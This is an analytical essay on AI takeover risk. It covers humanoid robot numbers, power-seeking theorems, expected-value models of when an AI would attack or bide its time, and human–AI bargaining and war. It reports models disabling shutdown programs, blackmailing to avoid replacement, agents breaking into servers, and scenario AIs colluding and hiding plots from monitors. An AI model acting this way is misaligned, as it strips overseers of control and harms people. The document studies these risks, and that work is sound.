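Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body said that China alone had shipped more than 40,000, according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Different definitions of a humanoid may explain part of the gap. El Diario's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree, one of the two largest makers, objects to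 counting robots on wheels.

All three research firms agree that shipments at least tripled in a year. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of about 60,000 robots in 2026 and half a million a year by 2030, which implies growth of about 70 percent a year. If that growth continued, the world would make a million robots a month around 2036, eight years later than in *AI 2027*. If output tripled every year instead, it would reach that level around 2031.

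Most of these robots don't yet do the work a takeover would require. According to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario, 33.6 percent went to entertainment and shows, 27 percent to research and producing data, and only 12.8 percent, fewer than 3,000 robots, to manufacturing. Smart Analytics Global says more than 70 percent went to "industrial and commercial applications", but a robot that greets customers in a shop could count as commercial.

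Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better AI could quickly make existing bodies much more useful. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, points to the hardware. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. A human body also works for decades and heals when cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is no use to a business. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do a lot, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

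### How far present evidence goes

| Job | Evidence so far | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in operation | In July 2026, AI agents worked together for about five days without human direction | Whether they could last for months while people tried to delete them |
| Gain resources | The same agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers | Whether they could pay for their own computing, which OpenAI supplied |
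| Secure human helpers | Human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more accurate. More than 300 million people used AI tools every month in 2024, according to Vermeer and colleagues | Whether a model could get people to take serious personal risks for it |
| Secure machine helpers | Companies shipped roughly 19,000 to 40,000 humanoid robots in half a year | How many do useful work, and for how long without repair |
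| Neutralise armed opposition | Armies use AI to propose targets and guide drones | Whether a system could control a whole force, or stop others from resisting |
| Run energy, chip and factory supply | Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it | The real number, which nobody has worked out |

It is easy to read too much into the evidence on persuasion. Someone who changes an opinion after talking to a chatbot risks nothing and can change it back the next day, while an accomplice would have to keep a secret for months and ignore warnings from colleagues. But a system that gives good advice every day may earn enough trust that it never has to argue for anything dramatic, and short experiments are bad at measuring that kind of trust.

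A laboratory trial can test whether AI helps novices carry out basic biological procedures. A positive result would show that a model can teach beginners, but not that it could invent a new weapon or run a laboratory by itself. If the trial found no benefit, that would be weak evidence about how much the model could help experts. Neither result would show that a biological attack could defeat every army. Even in *AI 2027*, some people survive the biological attack in bunkers and submarines, and the AI needs drones to find them.

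### The case against a takeover, and the replies

Sceptics' best evidence comes from the physical world. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes two bottlenecks they expect. A shortage of computing power limits how quickly AI improves, and factory building times and regulations limit how quickly AI changes the economy. Lee adds the problem of *tacit knowledge*, skills that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

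Cotra replies that chip companies will have a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, because demand for AI chips already exceeds what they can make. An AI system might also learn on the job as a new employee does, performing badly at first. She also thinks a very capable system might manage without robots, for example by using tiny machines based on biology. This is hard to rule out, but so far it is only speculation.

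Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI could do without humans. Cotra (2026) estimates in *Self-sufficient AI* that this could plausibly happen in 5 to 10 years, and in the debate she calls it more likely than not within 10. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. His favourite comparison is a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier and still haven't. That business has thin profits, so it may be a poor guide to chip factories, where automation could be worth far more. But Lee has the stronger argument on reliability, because higher profits don't make motors last longer.

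An AI population could take over before it was completely self-sufficient. Cotra asks how many people it would need if it could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would still take tens of millions of people because the work is so spread out; a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people would be needed, since a few thousand might be coerced or willing helpers, while tens of millions would be very hard to control against their will.

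Secrecy is another difficulty. Suppose 1,000 copies take part in a plot and each has a 0.1 percent chance of giving it away. If the chances are independent, the plot has a 37 percent chance of staying secret, and with a million copies it has almost no chance. But copies of one model are not independent. If one copy would keep quiet in a given situation, the others probably would too, so the plot could be much more likely to stay secret, or it could fail the first time anyone asked the right question. Discovery may not be enough to stop the plot. In *AI 2027*, monitoring catches Agent-4 and the evidence reaches the newspapers, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

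Defenders would also have AI, and probably much more computing power than a system in hiding. Karnofsky replies that this advantage doesn't help if the defenders' AI systems switch sides, as happens in *AI 2027*, where the Chinese AI sees through Agent-5 but makes a deal with it instead of warning anybody. His argument works only if systems from rival companies would rather trust each other than their owners. If even a few stayed loyal, they could expose the plot and help defeat it, so whether AI systems would collude may be the most important disagreement in this debate.

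Coordination is difficult even among copies of the same model. The July agents' uneven discipline mattered little when they were breaking into servers, but it would matter far more in a takeover, where one premature attack could alert every government. Better models will probably coordinate better, but copies that spend months on different tasks, with different information, could come to disagree about when to act.

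### Losing power without a fight

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Voters and shoppers have some deliberate influence, but a state also looks after its citizens because it needs their work and taxes, and companies make what people want because workers have wages to spend. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of the economy for over a century.

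If AI does the work instead, this dependence on human workers weakens, and each step toward replacing them makes the next harder to resist. A company that insists on human managers loses to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it easier to give those jobs to AI. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws that might have protected human jobs.

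Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably, perhaps on a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities. The economy could grow quickly in either case, so the usual economic statistics might not reveal the problem.

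Most of the objections to the idea of a takeover don't apply here, because AI systems wouldn't need to keep a plot secret, defeat an army or coordinate their copies. Even systems that do exactly what their owners ask could bring it about. Physical bottlenecks still matter, however, because people can go on strike as long as tens of millions of them are needed to keep the mines, power stations and chip factories running.

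*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. This is a real weakness because people who are losing jobs and influence may vote to slow AI down while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to weaken as human economic power declines, but they don't show that it would fail. It might well succeed in only some countries, which would then have to compete with countries that hadn't slowed down.

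## Which goals would lead an AI system to seek total control

An AI system could be able to take over the world and have no reason to try. Most people who worry about an attempt think a system would seek power as an *instrumental goal*, which is something wanted because it helps to reach other goals, rather than for its own sake. Most people want money in this way. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, they claim that a highly intelligent system will probably want to survive, keep its goals unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wants. Bostrom adds that intelligence doesn't favour any particular final goal. A highly intelligent system might want only to calculate digits of π, and it would still have a reason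 to acquire computers and remove anyone who might switch it off.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built this idea into a longer argument that misaligned AI systems could seek power and permanently disempower humanity. He focuses less than some writers on one actor coming to dominate the world. The more specific idea that a single system would seek total control rests on five claims:

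1. The system has goals that reach beyond its current task.
2. Power would help it achieve them.
3. More power would help more, with no natural stopping point.
4. It could gain control over everything.
5. Nothing it values rules this out.

If any of these is false for a particular system, this line of argument doesn't show that the system would seek total control.

### Goals that reach beyond the task

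Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that an AI system must care about results far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish some code, for example, might benefit from stolen computers but has no time to steal them. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI that plans over unlimited time, but companies do want systems that can help a business grow for five years. A system trained to avoid harm might also come to care about harm in the distant future without anyone intending it.

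Accidents of this kind have happened on a small scale. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced AI from this, because the agent was very simple and any current language model could explain its mistake. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but much weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had its own laboratory. A system can describe a value correctly and not act on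 it, as some agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The most precise support for the second claim is a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper studies an agent that moves between a fixed number of states, each with its own reward, and always follows the best possible plan. It measures a state's power by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals.

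Suppose an agent can choose one of *n* final states and stay there, and each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. With only one state available, the agent can expect 1/2. With two, it picks the better one and can expect 2/3. In general,

average best reward = n / (n + 1)

An agent that people have shut down has no further choices. If there are ten possible final states, one of which is shutdown, and ten different rewards are assigned to them, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the possible assignments. In the rest, the best plan is to avoid shutdown. The theorem extends this reasoning to much more complicated environments, provided they have certain symmetries. For any set of rewards, at least as many of the ways to assign them to states make it best to keep more options open as make it best to give them up. This is what "most" means in the theorem. In Pac-Man, for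 example, most ways of rewarding the states make it best to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's normal score.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many agents that plan imperfectly. Neither result concerns world takeover, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would take resources from others. They say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

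The formula also gives reason to doubt the third claim, that more power keeps helping. Going from one option to nine raises the average best reward from 0.5 to 0.9, but going from nine to 99 raises it only to 0.99. Extra power never hurts the agent in this example, but it soon helps very little. In the version of the theorem that covers shutdown, the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, so losses along the way don't count. A real system might count the losses from a war and decide that an extra 0.09 didn't justify them.

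In another objection, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most agents should go there and stay. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make AI harmless. If it is wrong because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict the agent's behaviour.

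Thorstad also questions whether the shuffles are relevant to real agents. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but his upbringing made that swap very unlikely. Training could also make such swaps unlikely in an AI system, though less reliably. Turner and colleagues accept that developers usually try to choose good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad power-seeking. So the theorem is most useful when nobody knows anything about a system's goals, and much of the disagreement is about how much developers do know.

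### Useful power and worthwhile power

Bostrom moves too quickly from "power would be useful" to "the system will pursue it". Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail.

Gallow examines how much follows from rationality alone by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. When it has three or more, it is modestly biased towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. In one example with three options, the agent picks the most predictable one 38 percent of the time and the least predictable 29 percent. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. The preference for predictable options might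 even discourage a takeover attempt, which would leave more to chance than most plans.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the idea that rational agents tend to protect their goals. They argue that an agent is not irrational just because it changes its goal. If they are right, a rational system might let its developers retrain it.

A trained system's desires aren't random, however. Gallow grants Bostrom the assumption that they are for the sake of argument, and says that understanding the real dangers will take more empirical work. A company that rewards a system for completing long and difficult projects may be selecting for goals that money, computers and staying switched on would help it achieve. It may also be selecting for obedience, and we can't tell from arguments about random desires which tendency would be stronger.

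Even a system that wants power may not want all of it. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank, and he thinks most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists a similar objection, that capable humans aren't all dangerously power-seeking. This is partly because they have decent values and partly because they couldn't get away with it. Carlsmith notes that societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he doubts that any person deserves to be trusted with unlimited power. Human history therefore provides little evidence about what a moderately decent agent would do if world domination were easy.

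AI systems might also gain total control collectively, without any one of them seeking it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as the claim that power-seeking could scale up "in aggregate". Thousands of systems might each keep control of a budget, a network or a company, until people no longer controlled anything important.

### When an attempt would be worth it

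Suppose a system can either try to take control or carry on with its work. Let *p* be its chance of success, *T* the value it places on success, *F* the value it places on failure, and *S* the value of not trying. An attempt is worthwhile, by its own standards, if

pT + (1 − p)F > S

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the condition for attacking becomes *p* > *S*, where *p* is the chance of success and *S* is how fully ordinary work satisfies the system's goal. A *satiable goal* is one that a modest amount of resources can satisfy almost fully. If ordinary work already satisfies a system's goal to 0.95, the system will attack only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. If ordinary work satisfies the goal only to 0.01, any chance above 1 percent is enough.

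The prospect of shutdown can make a contented system dangerous. If there is a 50 percent chance that people will shut the system down before it achieves anything, and it values this outcome at 0, *S* falls from 0.95 to 0.475. At a 90 percent chance, *S* is only 0.095, and a system with very modest aims would fight for a one in ten chance of success.

The table shows the chance of success that different systems would need. In the last column, the system faces no threat of shutdown but values failure at −1, much worse than nothing.

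| How well ordinary work satisfies the goal | Left alone | 50% chance of shutdown | Failure valued at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 47.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% | 50.5% |

Making failure more unpleasant has the largest effect on the greediest system, but only if the system really does mind failing that much.

Carlsmith uses a similar framework, with the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has about a 50 percent chance of getting away with it, and would then have to spend her life on the run. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, wants the money, minds stealing and fears getting caught. He thinks writers on AI have often skipped these details because they imagined a superintelligence that could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system has little reason to fear failure. With a 99 percent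 chance of success, even the contented system in the first row would attack. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" but not certain that very fast progress would give the first superintelligence this advantage, because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help guard against it.

Holding back also has value because the system can try later. A system with a 30 percent chance of taking control today and a 90 percent chance next year would usually do better to wait, and while it waited it would look just like a system that was content without total control.

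### Saklakov's model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out the effect of shutdown over time. In his model, a system earns a reward *r* at every step, such as every day. At each step there is a probability *q* that people shut it down for good. The system also discounts the future, so that a reward one step later is worth only γ times as much, where γ is a number below 1. A patient system has a γ close to 1. If it cooperates, it can expect a total of

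r / (1 − γ(1 − q))

It can instead attack at once, which costs *C* and one step's reward but removes the threat for ever:

−C + γr / (1 − γ)

The system attacks if the second total is larger. These are the results when *r* is 1. The last row, with no risk of shutdown, follows from Saklakov's formulas but is not one of his examples.

| Patience (γ) | Risk of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Value of attacking, before cost | Highest cost worth paying |
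|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | none |
| 0.99 | 0% | 100 | 99 | none |

A patient system would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1 percent risk. An impatient one wouldn't attack even if attacking lost it no reward, because it cares too little about the future. In this model, a system that nobody threatens has no motive to attack, however patient it is, because it already receives everything it wants at every step. The model therefore applies to a system that wants to be left alone, but not to one that wants more resources.

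Saklakov makes several assumptions that favour an attack. The attack always succeeds, the risk of shutdown never changes, and the system has no objection to harming people. The first assumption matters a great deal. If a failed attack ends in shutdown, the patient system in the top row needs at least a 51 percent chance of success even when the attack costs nothing:

50.25 ÷ 99 ≈ 0.51

One way to model an aligned system is to assume that it would always lose more by attacking than it would gain. This describes the kind of system people want, but it doesn't show how to build one.

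He also cites Turner and colleagues for the claim that a misaligned system would avoid shutdown for "almost all" possible rewards. Their theorem guarantees only that rewards that favor avoiding shutdown are at least as common as rewards that favor shutdown. In the example with ten final states, shutdown was still the best choice in one shuffle out of ten.

The risk of shutdown may not stay fixed, because people who come to distrust the system would probably become more willing to switch it off. If the risk per step rises from 1 to 5 percent, the value of cooperating falls from about 50 to about 17 for the patient system, which makes an attack far more attractive. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible with a system that would lose nothing by attacking, since people would expect the attack and strike first. His game does not include the option of a deal between the two sides.

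### A milk run, a survivor and a collector of digits

Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Taking over the world would delay the delivery, and once the milk arrives, the system has no remaining goal that an army would serve. The real risk is that its developers are wrong about its goal, which might instead be, for example, to keep delivering milk forever.

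A system that wants only to keep running is harder to judge. Suppose its owners have a 1 percent chance of switching it off in any year. If it cares about the next year, *S* is 0.99, so it should attack only if it is almost certain to win. If it cares about the next century, its chance of lasting that long without a fight is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so it should accept much worse odds. If its owners plan to delete it tomorrow, it has nothing to lose by attacking. This system wants power only to stay safe, but anyone with enough skill or weapons might threaten it one day, so wanting perfect safety could lead it to want control over every state.

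An AI system whose goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible can always use another computer. Suppose that it values every digit equally, and that its normal work gives it a millionth of the digits it could calculate with all the world's resources. It would then try to seize total control even if its chance of success were only about one in a million. Threats would hardly deter it, because it could lose only the millionth it already has. Its best reason to wait would be that its chances may improve.

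Most real systems would probably have a mixture of goals, which would make them harder to predict than any of these examples. A system might have a main task that it can finish to its satisfaction, a weak preference for staying switched on, and a slight tendency to acquire more computing power than it needs. The examples suggest that whether a system would seek total control depends less on what its goal is about than on how much would satisfy the goal and how far into the future it extends.

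### Why a narrow goal can need a lot of power

Calculating π is a narrow goal but not a satiable one. Some goals have a clear end but still give a system reason to seek more resources, because they are very hard to reach. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The agent needs only one proof. But if it has a 1 percent chance of finding the proof with the computers it owns, and a successful takeover would make the proof certain, then *S* is 0.01 and the agent is in the same position as a very greedy system.

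Instructions can have the same effect. Thorstad's question to GPT-4o came from an example by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours because this is the quickest way to test its drugs. The goal is admirable and has an end point, but because the system must reach it as fast as possible, it always gains from having more test subjects.

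The agents in the July attack only had to pass a test, but many of their tasks were impossible, so they could gain almost nothing by working honestly, as in Minsky's example. The attack didn't require them to have power as a goal in itself.

### Values that stand in the way

A system might refuse to take control because it objects to what it would have to do, such as lying to people or killing them. In the inequality, this objection lowers the value of success. If success is worth only 0.9 to the system because of what it would have to do, and ordinary work is worth 0.95, it won't try to take control even if it is certain to win. The objection doesn't have to be very strong if the system is reasonably content with ordinary work.

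A greedy system needs a much stronger objection to taking power, and that objection has to rule out the right things. Carlsmith warns that a very capable system would have many routes to power and might find one that its scruples don't forbid. For example, a system that won't physically hurt anyone might still lock people out of their own computers. Developers would be safer with a system that cares about people staying in control than with one that only avoids a list of methods. But they can't just make it dislike power, since a system that runs a company has to hire people, spend money and compete. It has to recognize which powers its owners meant to give it.

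### What models have shown so far

Experiments have mostly tested whether models resist interference. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, gave models simple problems to solve and warned them that their computer was about to shut down. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown program, in some cases after an explicit instruction to let it run. This looks like a small example of an instrumental goal, because a model can't finish its problems if the computer is off. It doesn't have to value its own survival to behave this way.

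Another experiment that year came closer to testing whether models act to preserve themselves. Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many threatened to reveal the affair, and some did so even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal. Anthropic had deliberately left them few gentler options and knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have been imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. A model that blackmails someone to avoid replacement could do real damage, whatever its reason.

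Most of the 2026 incidents involve models trying too hard to finish a task, such as completing a visa form or passing a hacking test. Some of the July agents ended their own runs to help other agents, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to keep running.

There is good evidence that models will break rules to finish a task, and some evidence, from artificial situations, that they will act to avoid replacement. None of these cases shows a model seeking lasting power that it didn't need for the task or for its own protection. That is reassuring about the models tested, but most of them worked on short tasks and had no realistic chance of taking control. Even a model that wanted total control would therefore have had good reason not to try.

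## Whether humans and AI systems would fight or bargain

An AI system that wants more than people give it could make a deal instead of attacking or accepting its situation. Human enemies usually make deals, because war destroys things that both sides could have shared. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether this reason for peace would also hold between people and AI systems with roughly human abilities but different goals. He sees a significant chance that it wouldn't, though he doesn't put a number on it.

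### Why a deal usually beats a war

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a good explanation of war has to show what stops the two sides from reaching a settlement. Both know beforehand that war will destroy lives and resources, so they should be able to find terms that give each of them at least as much as it expects from fighting.

In the *bargaining model*, two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, but the war destroys a fraction *d* of it. If A's chance of winning is *p*, the two sides can expect this from a war:

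A: p(1 − d)

B: (1 − p)(1 − d)

Suppose each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy 20 percent of the pot. Each then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A will accept any share above 0.4, and so will B, which means that A can't get more than 0.6. Any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both sides than war. In general, the *bargaining range* for A's share runs

from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

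and its width is always *d*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. (Goldstein's paper prints the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what B expects from war.) The deal need not be fair. If A had a 90 percent chance of winning, the range would run from 0.72 to 0.92.

The model treats humanity as one player and AI as another. Goldstein thinks the AI side could be a single system, a swarm of copies or an alliance of different systems, and that it wouldn't need a government to fight something like a guerrilla war. But it might need one to make peace, because if thousands of systems can each attack on their own, a deal with one does not bind the rest.

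### Misjudged strength

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Let *p*₁ be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and *p*₂ be B's estimate of A's chance. A demands at least *p*₁(1 − *d*), and B demands at least (1 − *p*₂)(1 − *d*). They can settle only if these demands add up to no more than 1, which means

p₁ − p₂ ≤ d / (1 − d)

When war destroys 20 percent of the pot, the two sides can settle only if A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by no more than 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points. Suppose A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, while B thinks A has only a 40 percent chance. A demands at least 0.56 of the pot and B demands at least 0.48, which add up to more than the whole pot. If B had put A's chance at 50 percent, it would have demanded only 0.4, and they could have settled. Only overconfidence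 causes this problem, because excessive pessimism on both sides widens the range of settlements they would accept.

Two sides that disagree about their relative strength can't easily settle the question by sharing information, because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may gain by hiding or exaggerating them. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, many Russians had a very low opinion of the Japanese army. A historian whom Fearon quotes suggests that Japanese secrecy may have been one reason. An AI system that had found a way into a military network would also have a reason for secrecy, since it couldn't prove it had access without showing people what to repair.

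Goldstein expects AI to be unusually hard to assess. A test score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Germs don't harm software, and developers can't reliably read a model's plans from its internals. These are good reasons to think nobody could predict the outcome, but the two sides might be equally unsure and still settle.

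Goldstein therefore adds reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems and people may analyse the same evidence differently, and many people may never take AI seriously as an opponent. If humans were certain they would win, they would demand 0.8 of the pot in the example above, and could reach no deal with a system that put its own chance of winning above 25 percent. His remedies, most of which would be useful even if no AI system ever threatened anyone, include better tests of abilities that matter in war, research into how models work inside, and wargames.

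### Shifting power

Even if both sides agree about who would win, a deal that both prefer to war can fail because one side can't trust the other to keep it. This *commitment problem* looks like the harder one with AI, because the systems keep improving.

Suppose humans and an AI system have to divide one pot worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. A war now would destroy 10 percent of both pots, and the winner would keep the rest. Humans would win with a chance of 0.8, so they can expect

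0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44

To avoid a war, the AI system can offer humans at most the whole first pot. When the two sides divide the second pot, the system is stronger and gives humans only what they could then expect from fighting.

| Humans' chance of winning later | Most they can get from peace | What they expect from war now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 + 0.54 = 1.54 | 1.44 |
| 0.49 | 1 + 0.44 = 1.44 | 1.44 |
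| 0.1 | 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 | 1.44 |

If humans' chance of winning falls only to 0.6, they have no reason to attack now. If it falls to 0.1, they do better by attacking at once. The AI system can expect only 0.36 from a war now. If it gave humans the whole first pot and half of the second, they would get 1.5 and it would get 0.5, so both would do better than in a war. But once the system is strong enough to keep nearly all of the second pot, it has no reason to hand over half, and humans can foresee this.

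This is the logic of preventive war. Fearon stresses that growing power alone doesn't explain such a war, because the rising side would rather make concessions than be attacked while it is weak. The other side may still attack because the rising side can't guarantee that it will honor a deal once it is stronger. The rising side may also see the attack coming and strike first.

Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He says large and sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous, because gradual ones may let the two sides adjust their bargain. He gives three reasons to expect AI's power to grow: models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI systems may speed up the development of better ones. By his reasoning, the predictable improvement should be the least dangerous of the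 three.

Some deals would shift power. A system that accepted a working off switch would have little left to bargain with afterwards. An off switch is also hard to divide, though Fearon doubts that indivisible issues often cause wars, since one side can usually compensate the other with something else. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on whether a system may improve itself, because even a limited right to do so would shift some power to the system. Going by the table, humans might accept a fall from 0.8 to 0.6, but only if they were confident that it would stop there.

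### Keeping a war limited

Two sides that are already fighting may still want to avoid the worst outcomes. Goldstein models their choice as a game called a *stag hunt*. The game is symmetric, so the table shows only what one side gets.

| | The other side holds back | The other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Let *q* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 0.4*q*, and total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). Holding back is better when

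0.4q > 0.1 + 0.2q

which is true when *q* is above one half. So each side holds back only if it thinks the other probably will too. Both could prefer a limited war and still end up in a total one. The threshold depends on the numbers: if a side that held back alone lost 0.2 instead of getting nothing, it would need to be 75 percent sure of the other.

Enemies in a war often can't talk, or don't believe each other when they do. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that they can still coordinate on a *focal point*, a solution that stands out to both. People who have to pick the same number without talking tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as a focal point for limiting the fighting. The limit is more likely to hold if both sides are able to break it, because each then knows that the other could answer in kind.

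AI systems may lack many of the things that make mutual restraint in war possible. Any copy of a general-purpose system could join the fighting, so there might be no AI civilians for people to spare in return for the safety of their own. Biological weapons would threaten only humans. Some of the AI's computers might be inside human cities, where people couldn't bomb them without killing other people.

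Goldstein probably overstates the difference when he says that AI may have no physical territory, since large data centres can't move. Both sides would need electricity, perhaps from the same grid, so a rule against attacking power stations might stand out to both. That rule would be much weaker once the AI had its own power supply.

He suggests creating focal points deliberately. One idea, which the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955, is to publish a "price list" of what the attacker would lose for each kind of attack. A human city might be matched with a particular cluster of computers. Another idea is to give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that there is a border to fight over, which would make a war easier to limit. But this would also strengthen the AI side by giving it a safe place to run its computers, which Karnofsky thinks a takeover would need.

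### Legal rights, deals and trade

AI systems would also have more reason to keep the peace if they gained more from it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their argument is based on human safety and doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

The law now treats an AI system as property that its owner may delete or retrain. If the system's goals differ from the company's, the company gains by replacing it, and the system can protect its goals only by resisting. Salib and Goldstein model this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which an "attack" by humans includes shutting the system down. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking earns more points whatever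 the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000. Threatening the system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be too fragile, though it seems like the natural solution. With this right, people could still make the system work for them. The system would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. People would have to get more than 3,000 from its work, or they would be better off leaving it alone. If the two sides have 5,000 to divide, the system can get 1,500 and people 3,500. If they have only 3,999, no division satisfies both. The system would also have to trust people to respect its right in the future, when its growing abilities might frighten them.

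Contracts avoid part of this difficulty because they create new value for the two sides to share. Salib and Goldstein have in mind ordinary bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain leaves both sides a little better off, and a war would end this trade. They don't propose a treaty in which each side promises not to destroy the other, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue over the breach.

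Suppose trade adds 3,000 points (an invented figure) to what each side gets from peace. Peace is then worth 6,000, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side keeps the peace only if it thinks the other probably will. If trade adds 7,000 points instead, each side need only think there is more than a one in six chance that the other will keep the peace. Trade can therefore greatly reduce the need for trust, though it doesn't remove it.

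People also need something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein argue that *comparative advantage* may provide it even if AI becomes better at every task. An AI system that can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs gains by paying a person $30 an hour to check a warehouse, even if it could check the warehouse faster itself.

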